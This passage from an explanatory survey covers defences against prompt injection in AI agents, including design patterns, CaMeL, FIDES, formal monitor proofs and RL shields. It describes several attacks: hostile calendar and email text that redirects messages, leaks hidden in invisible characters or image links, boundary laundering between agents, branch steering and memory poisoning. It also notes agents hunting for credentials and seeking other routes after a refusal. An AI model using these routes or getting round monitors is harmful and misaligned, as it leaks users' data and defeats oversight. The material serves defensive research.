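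Ma and colleagues' system, ARGUS, ties protection to the outcome instead of to one sequence of steps. It lets an agent replace a broken scanner with another one, but it blocks any upload of a file that has no valid scan, whichever tool the agent uses. It repeats the check immediately before the upload because the file may have changed since the scan. In a separate experiment, the researchers counted 97 violations in 288 runs without enforcement and none in 576 runs with it. The agent was supposed to stop if no safe route was left, and the researchers did not count stopping as a failure.

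The most dependable way to limit the agent that went looking for credentials is to keep useful credentials out of its reach. Anthropic's proxy for GitHub does this by keeping the real access token outside the sandbox. An agent that searches every file it can read will find only the limited credential, and the proxy will still check each request made with it.

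## Which agent designs withstand hostile text?

Tool lists, sandboxes and permission checks reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the same model still reads strangers' text and chooses the next tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that untrusted content an agent has read must be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, an agent that has read such content must have no tool that could corrupt or leak anything important. Its output needs limits too, because a link in a reply can leak private data, and a hostile sentence may mislead the next model that reads it.

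Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this principle, since it has powerful tools, takes on any task and reads whatever the task requires. They think agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They compare the problem to image recognition, where over a decade of research has not solved the problem of inputs designed to fool the software. According to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated twelve published defences in 2025 by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90 percent for most. Today's best models resist many more attacks, but a low attack success rate is still not a guarantee.

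Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore describe six designs that give up some tasks in return for protection. The request "send today's schedule to my boss" shows how they differ. Suppose the user is honest, the assistant already has the boss's address, and the attacker controls one entry in the user's calendar. The attacker may only need to send an invitation to place that entry there.

### Fixed actions and fixed plans

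The customer-service chatbot with three actions is an action-selector, the most restrictive design. Its model chooses only from a fixed list and never sees what an action returns. It can handle the calendar request only if the designer has already written an action that copies today's entries into an email and sends it to a stored address. The attacker's entry then appears in the email, and the boss may believe it. But the attacker's entry cannot change the other entries or the recipient, because no model on the user's side reads it. Action-selectors, like menu chat, are safe because a person can inspect every option before anyone uses it.

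However, someone has to write an action for every task an action-selector handles. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds all tax-related files on a computer and moves them to one folder. If the assistant is an action-selector, most of the work goes into writing the commands, and the user mostly loses the model's ability to recognise a tax document from its contents.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything except the user's request. For the calendar task, the plan is to read today's calendar and then send an email to john.doe@company.com. The model writes the body of the email after reading the calendar, and the software blocks any call outside the plan. The attacker cannot add a call or redirect the email but can still rewrite the whole body, for instance by asking the boss to approve a payment. The boss has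 good reason to trust the message because it comes from the user's account.

The attacker gains much more if the planned recipient is the attacker. Suppose an attacker emails the user asking for information, and the user tells the assistant to reply with it. The plan allows the assistant to search the user's mail and send a reply. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant search for something more sensitive and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, which the user could miss even when checking the draft. Similarly, if the plan is to find and move files, the assistant might move private ones to a public network drive. Fixing the tools in advance gives little protection if the attacker can choose their inputs.

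An agent cannot plan some tasks in advance. If a user asks it to complete today's items on a to-do list, it cannot know which tools it needs until it has read the list, which other people may have written. The remaining designs fix less of the plan in advance, but none of them lets an agent safely follow whatever instructions it finds.

### Separate models for reading

The map-reduce design gives each piece of untrusted material to a separate copy of a model, which has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer. A later step combines the answers. For example, if the task is to find this month's invoices, a separate copy reads each file and answers yes or no, and another model emails the matching files to the accounting department. A hostile file can be wrongly marked as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by sending a fake invoice. The file cannot affect how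 the agent treats the other files. Map-reduce is stricter in this respect than plan-then-execute, where one hostile calendar entry can change the entire email even though the plan is fixed.

For the calendar task, each copy could read one entry and return its start time, its end time and a category from a short list, such as "meeting" or "travel". Ordinary code would then write the email. The attacker could still make one false entry look like an all-day trip, but could not write a sentence to the boss or hide a real meeting. However, the boss's schedule would have no names or topics. If the designer adds a field for titles, the attacker can write in that field. An attacker who sends 50 invitations gets 50 lines in the schedule, because the design does not limit the number of entries.

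Map-reduce is a special case of the dual model design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The design divides the work between two models. The privileged model has the tools and takes instructions only from trusted sources, mainly the user. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it may turn hostile at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

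In the calendar task, the privileged model requests today's calendar. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then sends the quarantined model a request to turn $VAR1 into a readable schedule. The controller inserts the real text into this request and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to email $VAR2 to the boss. The privileged model never reads the calendar, so it can't follow instructions in the attacker's entry. The quarantined model may follow them, so the attacker can still rewrite the body of the email.

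Unlike a fixed plan, the dual model design lets the agent react to what it finds, within limits. Willison allows the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer if the controller has checked that it belongs to a fixed set, such as a list of categories. For example, the privileged model could get a yes or no answer on whether there are any meetings today, and skip the email if the answer is no.

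Answers need to be very short or come from a fixed list, because even short free text can contain an instruction. For a programming agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether this was safe and made up the function name "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which has 29 characters and spells out a command for deleting files.

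Willison called the dual model design "pretty bad" when he proposed it. It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output can also trick the user. A summary might include encoded private data, with instructions to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. If the summary can include images, loading one from the attacker's site can leak the data without the user's help. The controller therefore needs an allowlist for links and images too.

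### Programs and shorter memories

In the code-then-execute design, the model writes a complete program before it sees any untrusted text. For the calendar task, the program needs only three lines to read the calendar, call another model to format it and email the result to the boss. The attacker can again change only the body of the email. A program can do more than a fixed list of calls because it can contain loops and conditions. If the user wants to tell all regular collaborators about a holiday, the model cannot list the emails in advance, but it can write a loop that sends one to each person the program identifies.

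Context minimisation restricts the agent's actions least, and it protects against hostile text in the user's own request. The other designs mostly assume that this request is safe, but users may be hostile or may paste in text from a hostile website. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query for current offers, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer, so the model no longer has the discount instructions to follow. The customer can still influence the query, so the software has to check that too. Deleting the user's request would not help against the hostile calendar entry.

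### How CaMeL tracks each value

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented it and also pointed out a weakness in the dual model design. Willison (2025) repeats the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. The quarantined model has to extract the document's name and Bob's address from the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes cannot add a tool call, but can replace Bob's address. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

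The calendar task has the same weakness if the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to whoever organised the three o'clock meeting. CaMeL's privileged model turns this request into a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. Software called an interpreter runs the program line by line, and only the interpreter can call tools. To make sense of untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer to return, such as an email address.

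The interpreter also keeps a record of where each value came from.

| Step in the program | Value | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|
| Read today's calendar | The entries | Calendar |
| Ask the quarantined model for the organiser's address | The recipient | Calendar |
| Ask the quarantined model to format the entries | The body of the email | Calendar |
| Write the subject line "Today's schedule" | The subject | The privileged model's program |
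| Send the email | None until the policy check allows it | |

The recipient counts as coming from the calendar because the quarantined model derived it from the calendar's entries. A value inherits the origins of everything used to produce it, however many steps that took. CaMeL stores these origins in tags called capabilities, which also record who may read the value, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*.

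Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible email policy might accept a recipient only if the address came from the user or is in the user's contacts. If the attacker has substituted a new address, the interpreter refuses the call or prompts the user. However, this policy would still allow the email if the attacker substituted another contact's address.

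Tags that list who may read each piece of data can close that gap. Suppose the user, the boss and a colleague, Dana, may read the entry for a budget meeting, but only the user and Dana may read the entry for their private lunch. Only the user and Dana may then read a schedule that contains both entries. A policy that checks the tags would stop an attacker from sending the schedule to any other contact. It would also stop the user from sending it to the boss, who isn't allowed to read about the lunch, so the designer has to decide whether the user's explicit request should override the tags.

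Combining private and hostile text can make the tags even more restrictive. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent whose quarantined model receives an email along with the user's private notes. Without tags, an instruction hidden in the email can make the model quote the notes in its reply, which the program then sends. With tags, every reply counts as private because the notes were among its inputs, so the monitor refuses to send harmless replies as well as those that leak the notes.

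CaMeL does not prevent the false email body in the original request, because its tags record where text came from and cannot establish whether it is true. The policy allows the call because the boss's address comes from the user, but the attacker can still choose the text. A policy that required a trusted body would block the email altogether, because the schedule has to come from the untrusted calendar.

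### What CaMeL leaves to its users and its programs

CaMeL depends on somebody writing good policies and keeping them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving calls the policies don't settle. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

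A policy also checks only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company's security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed to specialists before the agent finishes. The agent breaks this rule by stopping too early, rather than by making any one call. In another example, an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the program against such rules before it runs. If it finds a way for the program to break a rule, it reports this to the privileged model, which can then repair the program.

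Hostile text can also influence which part of a program runs. If the program emails the boss when there is a meeting after five and emails an assistant otherwise, an attacker can make it email the boss by adding a late meeting. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. The attacker can pick only from actions that the privileged model wrote into the program, so the danger depends on what those actions are.

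Branch steering is more dangerous for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A program for browsing the web usually includes a step that closes cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, so that the agent's planned click opens the attacker's site. A policy for sending email can refer to recipients and readers, but the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect defences against this attack to reduce its success rate without ruling it out.

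*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track a secret that a program reveals by skipping a step. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and then removes the mark if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the removal, and CaMeL may treat the remaining mark as public even though it reveals the high balance.

### What FIDES adds with labels

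*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. Its planning model can look at the result of one tool call before it chooses the next, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program first. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, which developers use to build agents.

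FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label is "public" or "secret", or a list of permitted readers. When data is combined, the result gets the stricter label of each kind, so a text with one untrusted sentence is untrusted as a whole.

The labels also apply to the planning model's context, which is everything it has read so far. If the model reads an untrusted calendar entry, its context becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call it requests afterwards. A simple agent with these labels would be safe but nearly useless, because it could not take any consequential action after opening its first email.

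FIDES avoids this by hiding only the data that would lower the context's label. A mail server can often verify a sender's address and sets some timestamps itself, so the designer may label these fields as trusted and let the planning model see them. The subject and body of the email can contain anything, so FIDES stores them in variables and shows the model the variables' names instead. Willison's controller hides the whole email.

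For the calendar task, the planning model asks for the calendar, receives the variable names and requests an email to the boss with those variables in the body. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that fits this case well, in which the choice of tool and the recipient must be trusted but the message may be untrusted. If a plain list is enough for the user, the software can copy the entries into the email without any model reading them. The attacker then controls only the hostile entry, as with an action-selector, and not the whole body. If the user wants a summary, a quarantined model has to read the calendar, and a hostile entry could make that model return a blank page.

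FIDES also includes the type of an answer in its label. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planning model first sends a yes-or-no question to a quarantined model, and constrained decoding restricts the output to those two answers. The planning model then reads the answer, and if it is yes, a second query extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading. The yes-or-no answer is untrusted, but a policy can allow it because one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

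A one-bit answer can still cause harm if an important action depends on it. In this example, an attacker can also plant a hostile calendar entry by emailing a false meeting request, getting a yes and choosing the details of the event. If the question were whether to pay an invoice, a yes could cost the user money. Garby and colleagues add that, in a given run, the label doesn't show whether such an answer is the harmless exception the designer intended or a real leak. Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their tests.

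FIDES also lets the planning model open a variable and read the full text. The context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any further consequential calls. If a user asks a banking agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, the agent can read the file but cannot make the payment. Costa and colleagues consider such failures intended, since the software cannot determine whether the instructions come from the user's landlord or a thief.

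The protection depends on accurate labels. For their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the test attacks used it, but a company does not have a list of the attacks it will face. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because a transaction's amount was large, without reading the untrusted description, and the policy allowed this because amounts counted as trusted. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider may be able to set off the password change even though an amount cannot contain an instruction.

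### Messages between agents

Many companies now divide work between several agents, with a lead agent that uses the others as tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that running CaMeL in each agent does not protect the whole group.

Researchers built three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies. The lead agent could call one agent that read a database and another that sent emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user asked the lead agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

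The database agent and the lead agent both correctly stored the hidden instruction in variables hidden from their privileged models. The lead agent's program then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which was in effect "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" followed by the summary's text. An agent in such a group treats the agent that calls it as its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore treated the whole request as trusted, including the hidden instruction, and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

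Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a "message" and "variables". The message contains the instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The variables contain data, which that model cannot see. In one example, the message is "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content." The variables contain the recipient's name, Dora, and the text to send. The privileged model writes a program that refers to the variables by name, and the interpreter fetches their contents when the program runs.

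The interpreter enforces the separation by rejecting any message that depends on the output of a tool. Variables keep their tags when they move between agents, so a policy in the messaging agent can still depend on whether a text came from a database or a web page. Without the tags, each agent would have to trust the others' data or treat all of it as equally suspect.

Under this rule, the wording of requests between agents is fixed in advance, like that of SpeedChat phrases. The lead agent's program may contain several messages and choose one based on what a tool returns. Hostile data can influence this choice, as in branch steering, but cannot add a new message. The lead agent also cannot pass on an instruction it finds in a document, even if the user wants it to.

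Peters-Gill and colleagues' argument covers groups in which each agent has only one agent above it and agents communicate only through calls and replies across that link. Agents that share a memory, talk to each other as equals or pass messages in circles need further rules, because hostile text could return to a privileged model indirectly. Multi-CaMeL builds on CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the gap with skipped steps that Garby and colleagues found.

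Ordinary email carries no such tags. If the boss also has an AI assistant, that assistant receives the schedule as an email from a trusted colleague, and the email may still contain instructions from the attacker's calendar entry. The boss's assistant has to treat the whole email as untrusted, even though the sender's address is genuine.

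## What can be proved about a restricted agent?

Tool lists, sandboxes and policies on tool calls all depend on a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor stops a program if its next step would break a rule. This decision can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with different data.

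One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read" and from then on allows everything except sending.

Computer scientists call a rule of this type a safety property. It forbids something bad, and if the bad thing happens, an observer can point to the step where it did. Schneider proves that monitors can enforce only safety properties. For example, they cannot enforce a rule that a seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may then do nothing. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver at the next step, so the monitor never reaches a step that it should have stopped.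 Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a printer, because a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy directly, because whether a program leaks a password depends on what it would have sent if the password had been different, and the monitor observes only what the program actually sends. When a Toontown player clicked "Hello!", Disney's server could check that the phrase was on the menu, but not whether the player would have clicked something else if the password had begun with another letter. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as forbidding a program to send anything after it reads a file, but this also stops harmless messages.

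### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

The classic definition of secrecy, noninterference, dates from 1982. It requires that if two runs of a program differ only in their secrets, they look the same to an outside observer.

Brijesh Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses a calendar assistant to explain why noninterference is too strict for a useful agent. Alice's assistant answers emailed meeting requests with the times she is free, whoever sends them. Its answers depend on her calendar, so it violates noninterference by doing its job. Alice could instead list what the assistant may release, but every task would need its own list. Calling the assistant insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction would also be too crude. If an attacker's email tells it to send Alice's free times and it does, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would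 have revealed.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan on the same data under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The attacker chooses the untrusted text and sees the messages that come out. An agent leaks the difference between two values of a secret, such as two account numbers, if some text from the attacker makes it send different messages for each. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every difference the agent leaks, though perhaps in response to a different text. The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions before it is known whether they are needed, where the reference is the ordinary run of the program.

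The calendar assistant passes this test for the instruction to send the calendar, because a genuine request would make the reference agent send it too. The assistant would fail if it also held a password reset code and the attacker's email told it to include the code in its reply, because no email could make the reference agent do that.

Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose an agent's plan is to say whether one guess at a four-digit PIN is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. An honest run reveals only whether that one guess, out of 10,000 possible PINs, is correct. But for any two PINs, an attacker who guesses one of them can tell them apart from an honest run, so the agent still counts as relatively secure. Under a stricter version of the definition, the attacker's guess can't depend on the secret, and the agent no longer counts as secure.

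### The fence theorem

In another of Dongol's examples, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. An attacker sent the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the page's address. A "fence" is a rule that makes the monitor withdraw certain tools once the agent reads untrusted text.

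| Step | Leaky summariser | Fenced summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the account number | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent reads the attacker's email | Allowed | Allowed, and the monitor withdraws the fetching tool |
| Model obeys the email and asks for the attacker's page | Allowed, so the attacker receives the account number | Refused |
| Agent shows Alice the summary | Allowed | Allowed |

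The reference agent fetches nothing, whatever the email contains. The leaky summariser is therefore not relatively secure, but the fenced one is. The fence closely resembles Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file.

The fence theorem extends this result to every plan, every untrusted text and a wide range of model behaviour. It holds under the following conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call.
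- Nothing gives these tools back later in the run.
- Each injected instruction leads to a single tool call.
- The moment when the model obeys does not depend on secret data or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

If an agent runs indefinitely, the model must also eventually stop obeying injected instructions, or it will never return to the plan.

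The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor blocks it and nothing the attacker can see changes, so the reference agent waits. Every other step is part of the plan, and both agents take it under the same monitor in the same state. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. Unlike a measured success rate, this result does not weaken with repeated attacks.

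The third condition matters because an injection can do harm without calling a tool. In one example, the plan is to return an email to its sender, who is the attacker. If the injected instruction can run as a small program, it can replace the stored email with a secret, which the planned call then sends to the attacker. A sandbox that discards the program's changes prevents this, as long as the program can't call tools or read further text.

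Real models may not meet the fourth condition. Anthropic has seen agents look for another route after a refusal or an error, so the monitor's answers affect what they do next. A fence would still refuse such a model's calls to withdrawn tools, but the theorem does not cover the model. Dongol leaves this case to future work.

A fence can also stop the agent from doing its job. Dongol models a reported attack in which Alice asks an agent to address the open issues (problems reported by users) in her public GitHub project. An issue written by an attacker makes the agent copy private data into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. A fence that withdraws the tool for opening pull requests blocks the attack, but it also blocks any pull request the agent may need for the task Alice gave it.

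### When to withdraw a tool, and what to approve

A plan can include a step that removes the sending tool, rather than rely on an automatic fence. The position of that step in the plan then matters.

| Order of steps | What an injected instruction can send |
|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, withdraw tool | The secret |
| Read email, withdraw tool, read secret | Anything private that was already in the agent's memory |
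| Withdraw tool, read email, read secret | Nothing |

Withdrawing the tool just before the agent handles the secret is not enough, because the model can follow an instruction at any time after reading it, and the agent may hold private data from an earlier session.

Giving tools back is risky too. One of the example agents reads a private report each day and then an email. It gets its sending tool back with each new report, while yesterday's email is still in the model's context. The model can then follow instructions in yesterday's email and send today's report. Clearing the context before returning the tool prevents this only if the agent keeps nothing from the email elsewhere. For example, in the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT, a web page made the chatbot store an instruction in its long-term memory, which it loaded into every later conversation.

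Some tasks require the agent to send a message after reading untrusted text, so the user has to approve the message. If Alice approves one use of the sending tool, the permission covers the next message, whatever it contains. An injected call can then send private data and use up the permission, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted. If she approves the exact message instead, the monitor blocks any other message, and her reply can still be sent.

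Approving exact messages can still leak a little information. Suppose an injected instruction tells the agent to send a secret that happens to be identical to the reply Alice has just approved. The monitor allows the injected call, so the reply arrives one step early. An attacker can learn whether the secret matches the reply, but only by measuring when the reply arrives.

A saved permission in Claude Code may cover commands the user has never seen, so it is closer to approving a tool than to approving a call. The proof also assumes Alice's approval is trustworthy, so it offers no protection if she approves a dangerous call, as most testers did in Anthropic's study.

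### How far the proofs reach

Dongol assesses 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on assumptions such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. Eight of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example, although general theorems extend two of them. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, leaks however the text is marked, unless one assumes that the model respects the marking.

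The proofs, written with help from Claude Code, run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. This check shows that the theorems follow from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe a real agent. Dongol reports that the authors compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version.

Many agents and attacks fall outside the definitions. The definitions cover only leaks, so they do not count an injection that deletes Alice's files and reveals nothing. They also leave out side channels, such as guessing the content of encrypted messages from their length, groups of agents, and tools whose answers depend on the question, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The most important exclusion in practice is agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, which includes most programming agents.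 These agents have no plan for a reference agent to follow.

Relative security also does not measure whether an agent completes its tasks, which needs a separate check. As Dongol stresses, a monitor that refuses every call passes trivially, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and also sends nothing.

Making a monitor stricter can cause a relatively secure agent to fail. Suppose the agent's plan includes sending a secret report to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent send the same report to the same outsider by fetching a web page. The agent is relatively secure, because the injection reveals nothing new. If the designer then withdraws the sending tool but leaves the fetching tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the report but the injected agent still does, so the agent fails. This cannot happen with Schneider's safety properties, because forbidding more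 steps never breaks a rule that only forbids things.

### Shields computed from a model of the world

Another route to proof comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The program has to try actions to find out what they do, and some may be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a monitor called a shield. Software computes the shield's list of permitted actions from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, so the list doesn't have to be written by hand.

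One example is a tank that holds 100 litres of water and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second when a valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the program opens the valve, up to 6 litres may flow in before the program can close it, so a monitor that intervened only when the tank was nearly full would act too late. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

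*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation with a drone that delivers parcels among buildings. In a simplified version, the drone moves one cell at a time, north or east. Wind from the southwest may turn either move into a diagonal move northeast. A building fills the four lowest cells of column 5.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
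|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| D | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Building |
| C | Safe | Safe | Safe | Dangerous (1) | Building |
| B | Safe | Safe | Dangerous (2) | Dangerous (1) | Building |
| A | Safe | Dangerous (3) | Dangerous (2) | Dangerous (1) | Building |

The software works backwards from the building. It first marks every cell (shown as 1 in the table) where the wind could cause a crash in one step whichever way the drone flies. It then marks every cell from which the wind could force the drone into a marked cell, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits only moves that cannot end in a marked cell or the building, so the drone's menu changes with its position. In the bottom left corner, for instance, the drone may fly north but not east, although the building is four columns away.

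Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, a shielded program never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. This second result rules out a monitor that refuses everything, although such a monitor would satisfy relative security.

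The proof protects against the worst possible wind, and in a real city this might ground the drone. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe shields that accept a small risk. If x(s, h) is the lowest crash probability the drone can achieve over the next h steps from cell s, then

x(s, h) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the drone from s to s′. The value of x is 1 in a building, and 0 elsewhere when no steps remain. The shield permits an action if the sum for that action is at most a chosen limit.

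In one of the simulations, wind displaced the drone 5 percent of the time. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round the buildings. With limits of 3 and 5 percent, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero limit or no shield.

However, the shield applies the limit to each step separately. If each of four risky moves has a 10 percent chance of disaster and the limit is 10 percent, the shield may allow all four, for a total risk of 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). For the same reason, a limit on each payment does not cap an agent's total spending.

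A shield depends on an accurate model of its environment, which designers often lack. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield for a whole set of possible models, so that the program is safe with high confidence if the true model is in the set. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model while the program explores and updates the shield as the estimate improves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates both the model and the shield from a simulated grid world with lava or a pursuer. This shortcut is not available for an office agent, whose shield would need a model of how colleagues, websites and attackers respond.

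### Checking the plan before it runs

Schneider's limits apply to monitors that observe a program as it runs. Software that analyzes the whole program beforehand can examine every path the program might take, so it can also check that something good will happen. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this for an agent's plan.

In one example, the plan reads the messages in a workplace channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of five states, namely the start, the three steps and the end. It labels the address as tainted because it came from the quarantined model, and carries the label forward to the sending step. A program called a model checker then tests every path through the diagram against rules such as

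AG(send message → recipient trusted),

where A means "on every path" and G means "at every step". The plan breaks this rule, so the privileged model receives a description of the path that leads to the violation.

The rule that a security team must deal with every ticket needs one more symbol, F, for "at some later step":

AG(create ticket → AF(resolve ticket or pass it to specialists)).

If a plan creates a ticket and then stops, it fails the check before the agent acts. If the plan passes, the proof shows only that every path contains the right call. CaMeLoT does not check how the tools work internally, so the ticket may stay open if the tool fails.

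To keep the diagram finite, CaMeLoT ignores a plan's conditions and assumes the plan could take either branch or repeat a loop any number of times. This may block safe plans but does not hide unsafe paths. CaMeLoT also treats a source as tainted if it cannot determine in advance whether the source is trustworthy.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for a standard set of simulated tasks in this form. Most of the others depend on facts known only while the agent works, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies. On 97 tasks without attacks, 22 plans failed under both systems because they did not do what the user asked. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 and blocking 17. In a separate test, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, and a simplified version of CaMeL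 caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules in this test because CaMeL cannot express them, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds, not how often it would matter.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model chooses from a fixed set of rule types, and ordinary code writes the formula. Every formula was valid, but the model identified exactly the required actions for only 85 of the 97 tasks. When the model gets these actions wrong, the checker may prove that the plan does something the user did not ask for.

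### What the proofs take for granted

The three approaches have several assumptions in common.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every action passes through the monitor | The agent also has a browser or shell that the monitor does not see |
| The restricted program cannot change the monitor or its rules | The rules are in a file that the agent can edit |
| The labels or the model of the environment are correct | The water flows out faster than the designer thought |
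| The rule captures what people want | The list of forbidden ways to send a message leaves one out |

Proofs about secrecy need more assumptions. The attacker must not see refused calls, for example through an error message. Showing the user a reply must have no effect the attacker can observe, so the reply cannot load an image from the attacker's server. The agent must also forget untrusted text completely when it starts a new session.

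Designers can meet the first two assumptions with careful engineering if the agent has a few well-defined tools. Some test software for agents already checks every tool call and then runs it itself. Meeting the assumptions is much harder if the agent has a shell. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule has to cover them all.

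Assumptions about the outside world are harder still, because they can become false after the theorem is proved. An email service may start loading images automatically, or a company may open an internal wiki to its suppliers. With a shield, the program may at least detect that something is wrong, for instance when the water level falls faster than the model allows. An agent that leaks data through a channel nobody listed gets no such signal.

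As Dongol points out, a calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. A designer could easily label it as trusted because it belongs to the user, and every proof that uses the label would still be valid.

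## How much useful work do restricted agents lose?

An agent that refused every tool call would be safe but useless, so researchers count the legitimate tasks a restricted agent completes as well as the attacks it stops. Most results below come from the simulated workplaces introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024) or from later tests built on them.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Each of the four workplaces has its own tools, legitimate tasks and attacker goals. In Workspace, for example, the agent handles email, a calendar and files.

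| Workplace | Legitimate tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
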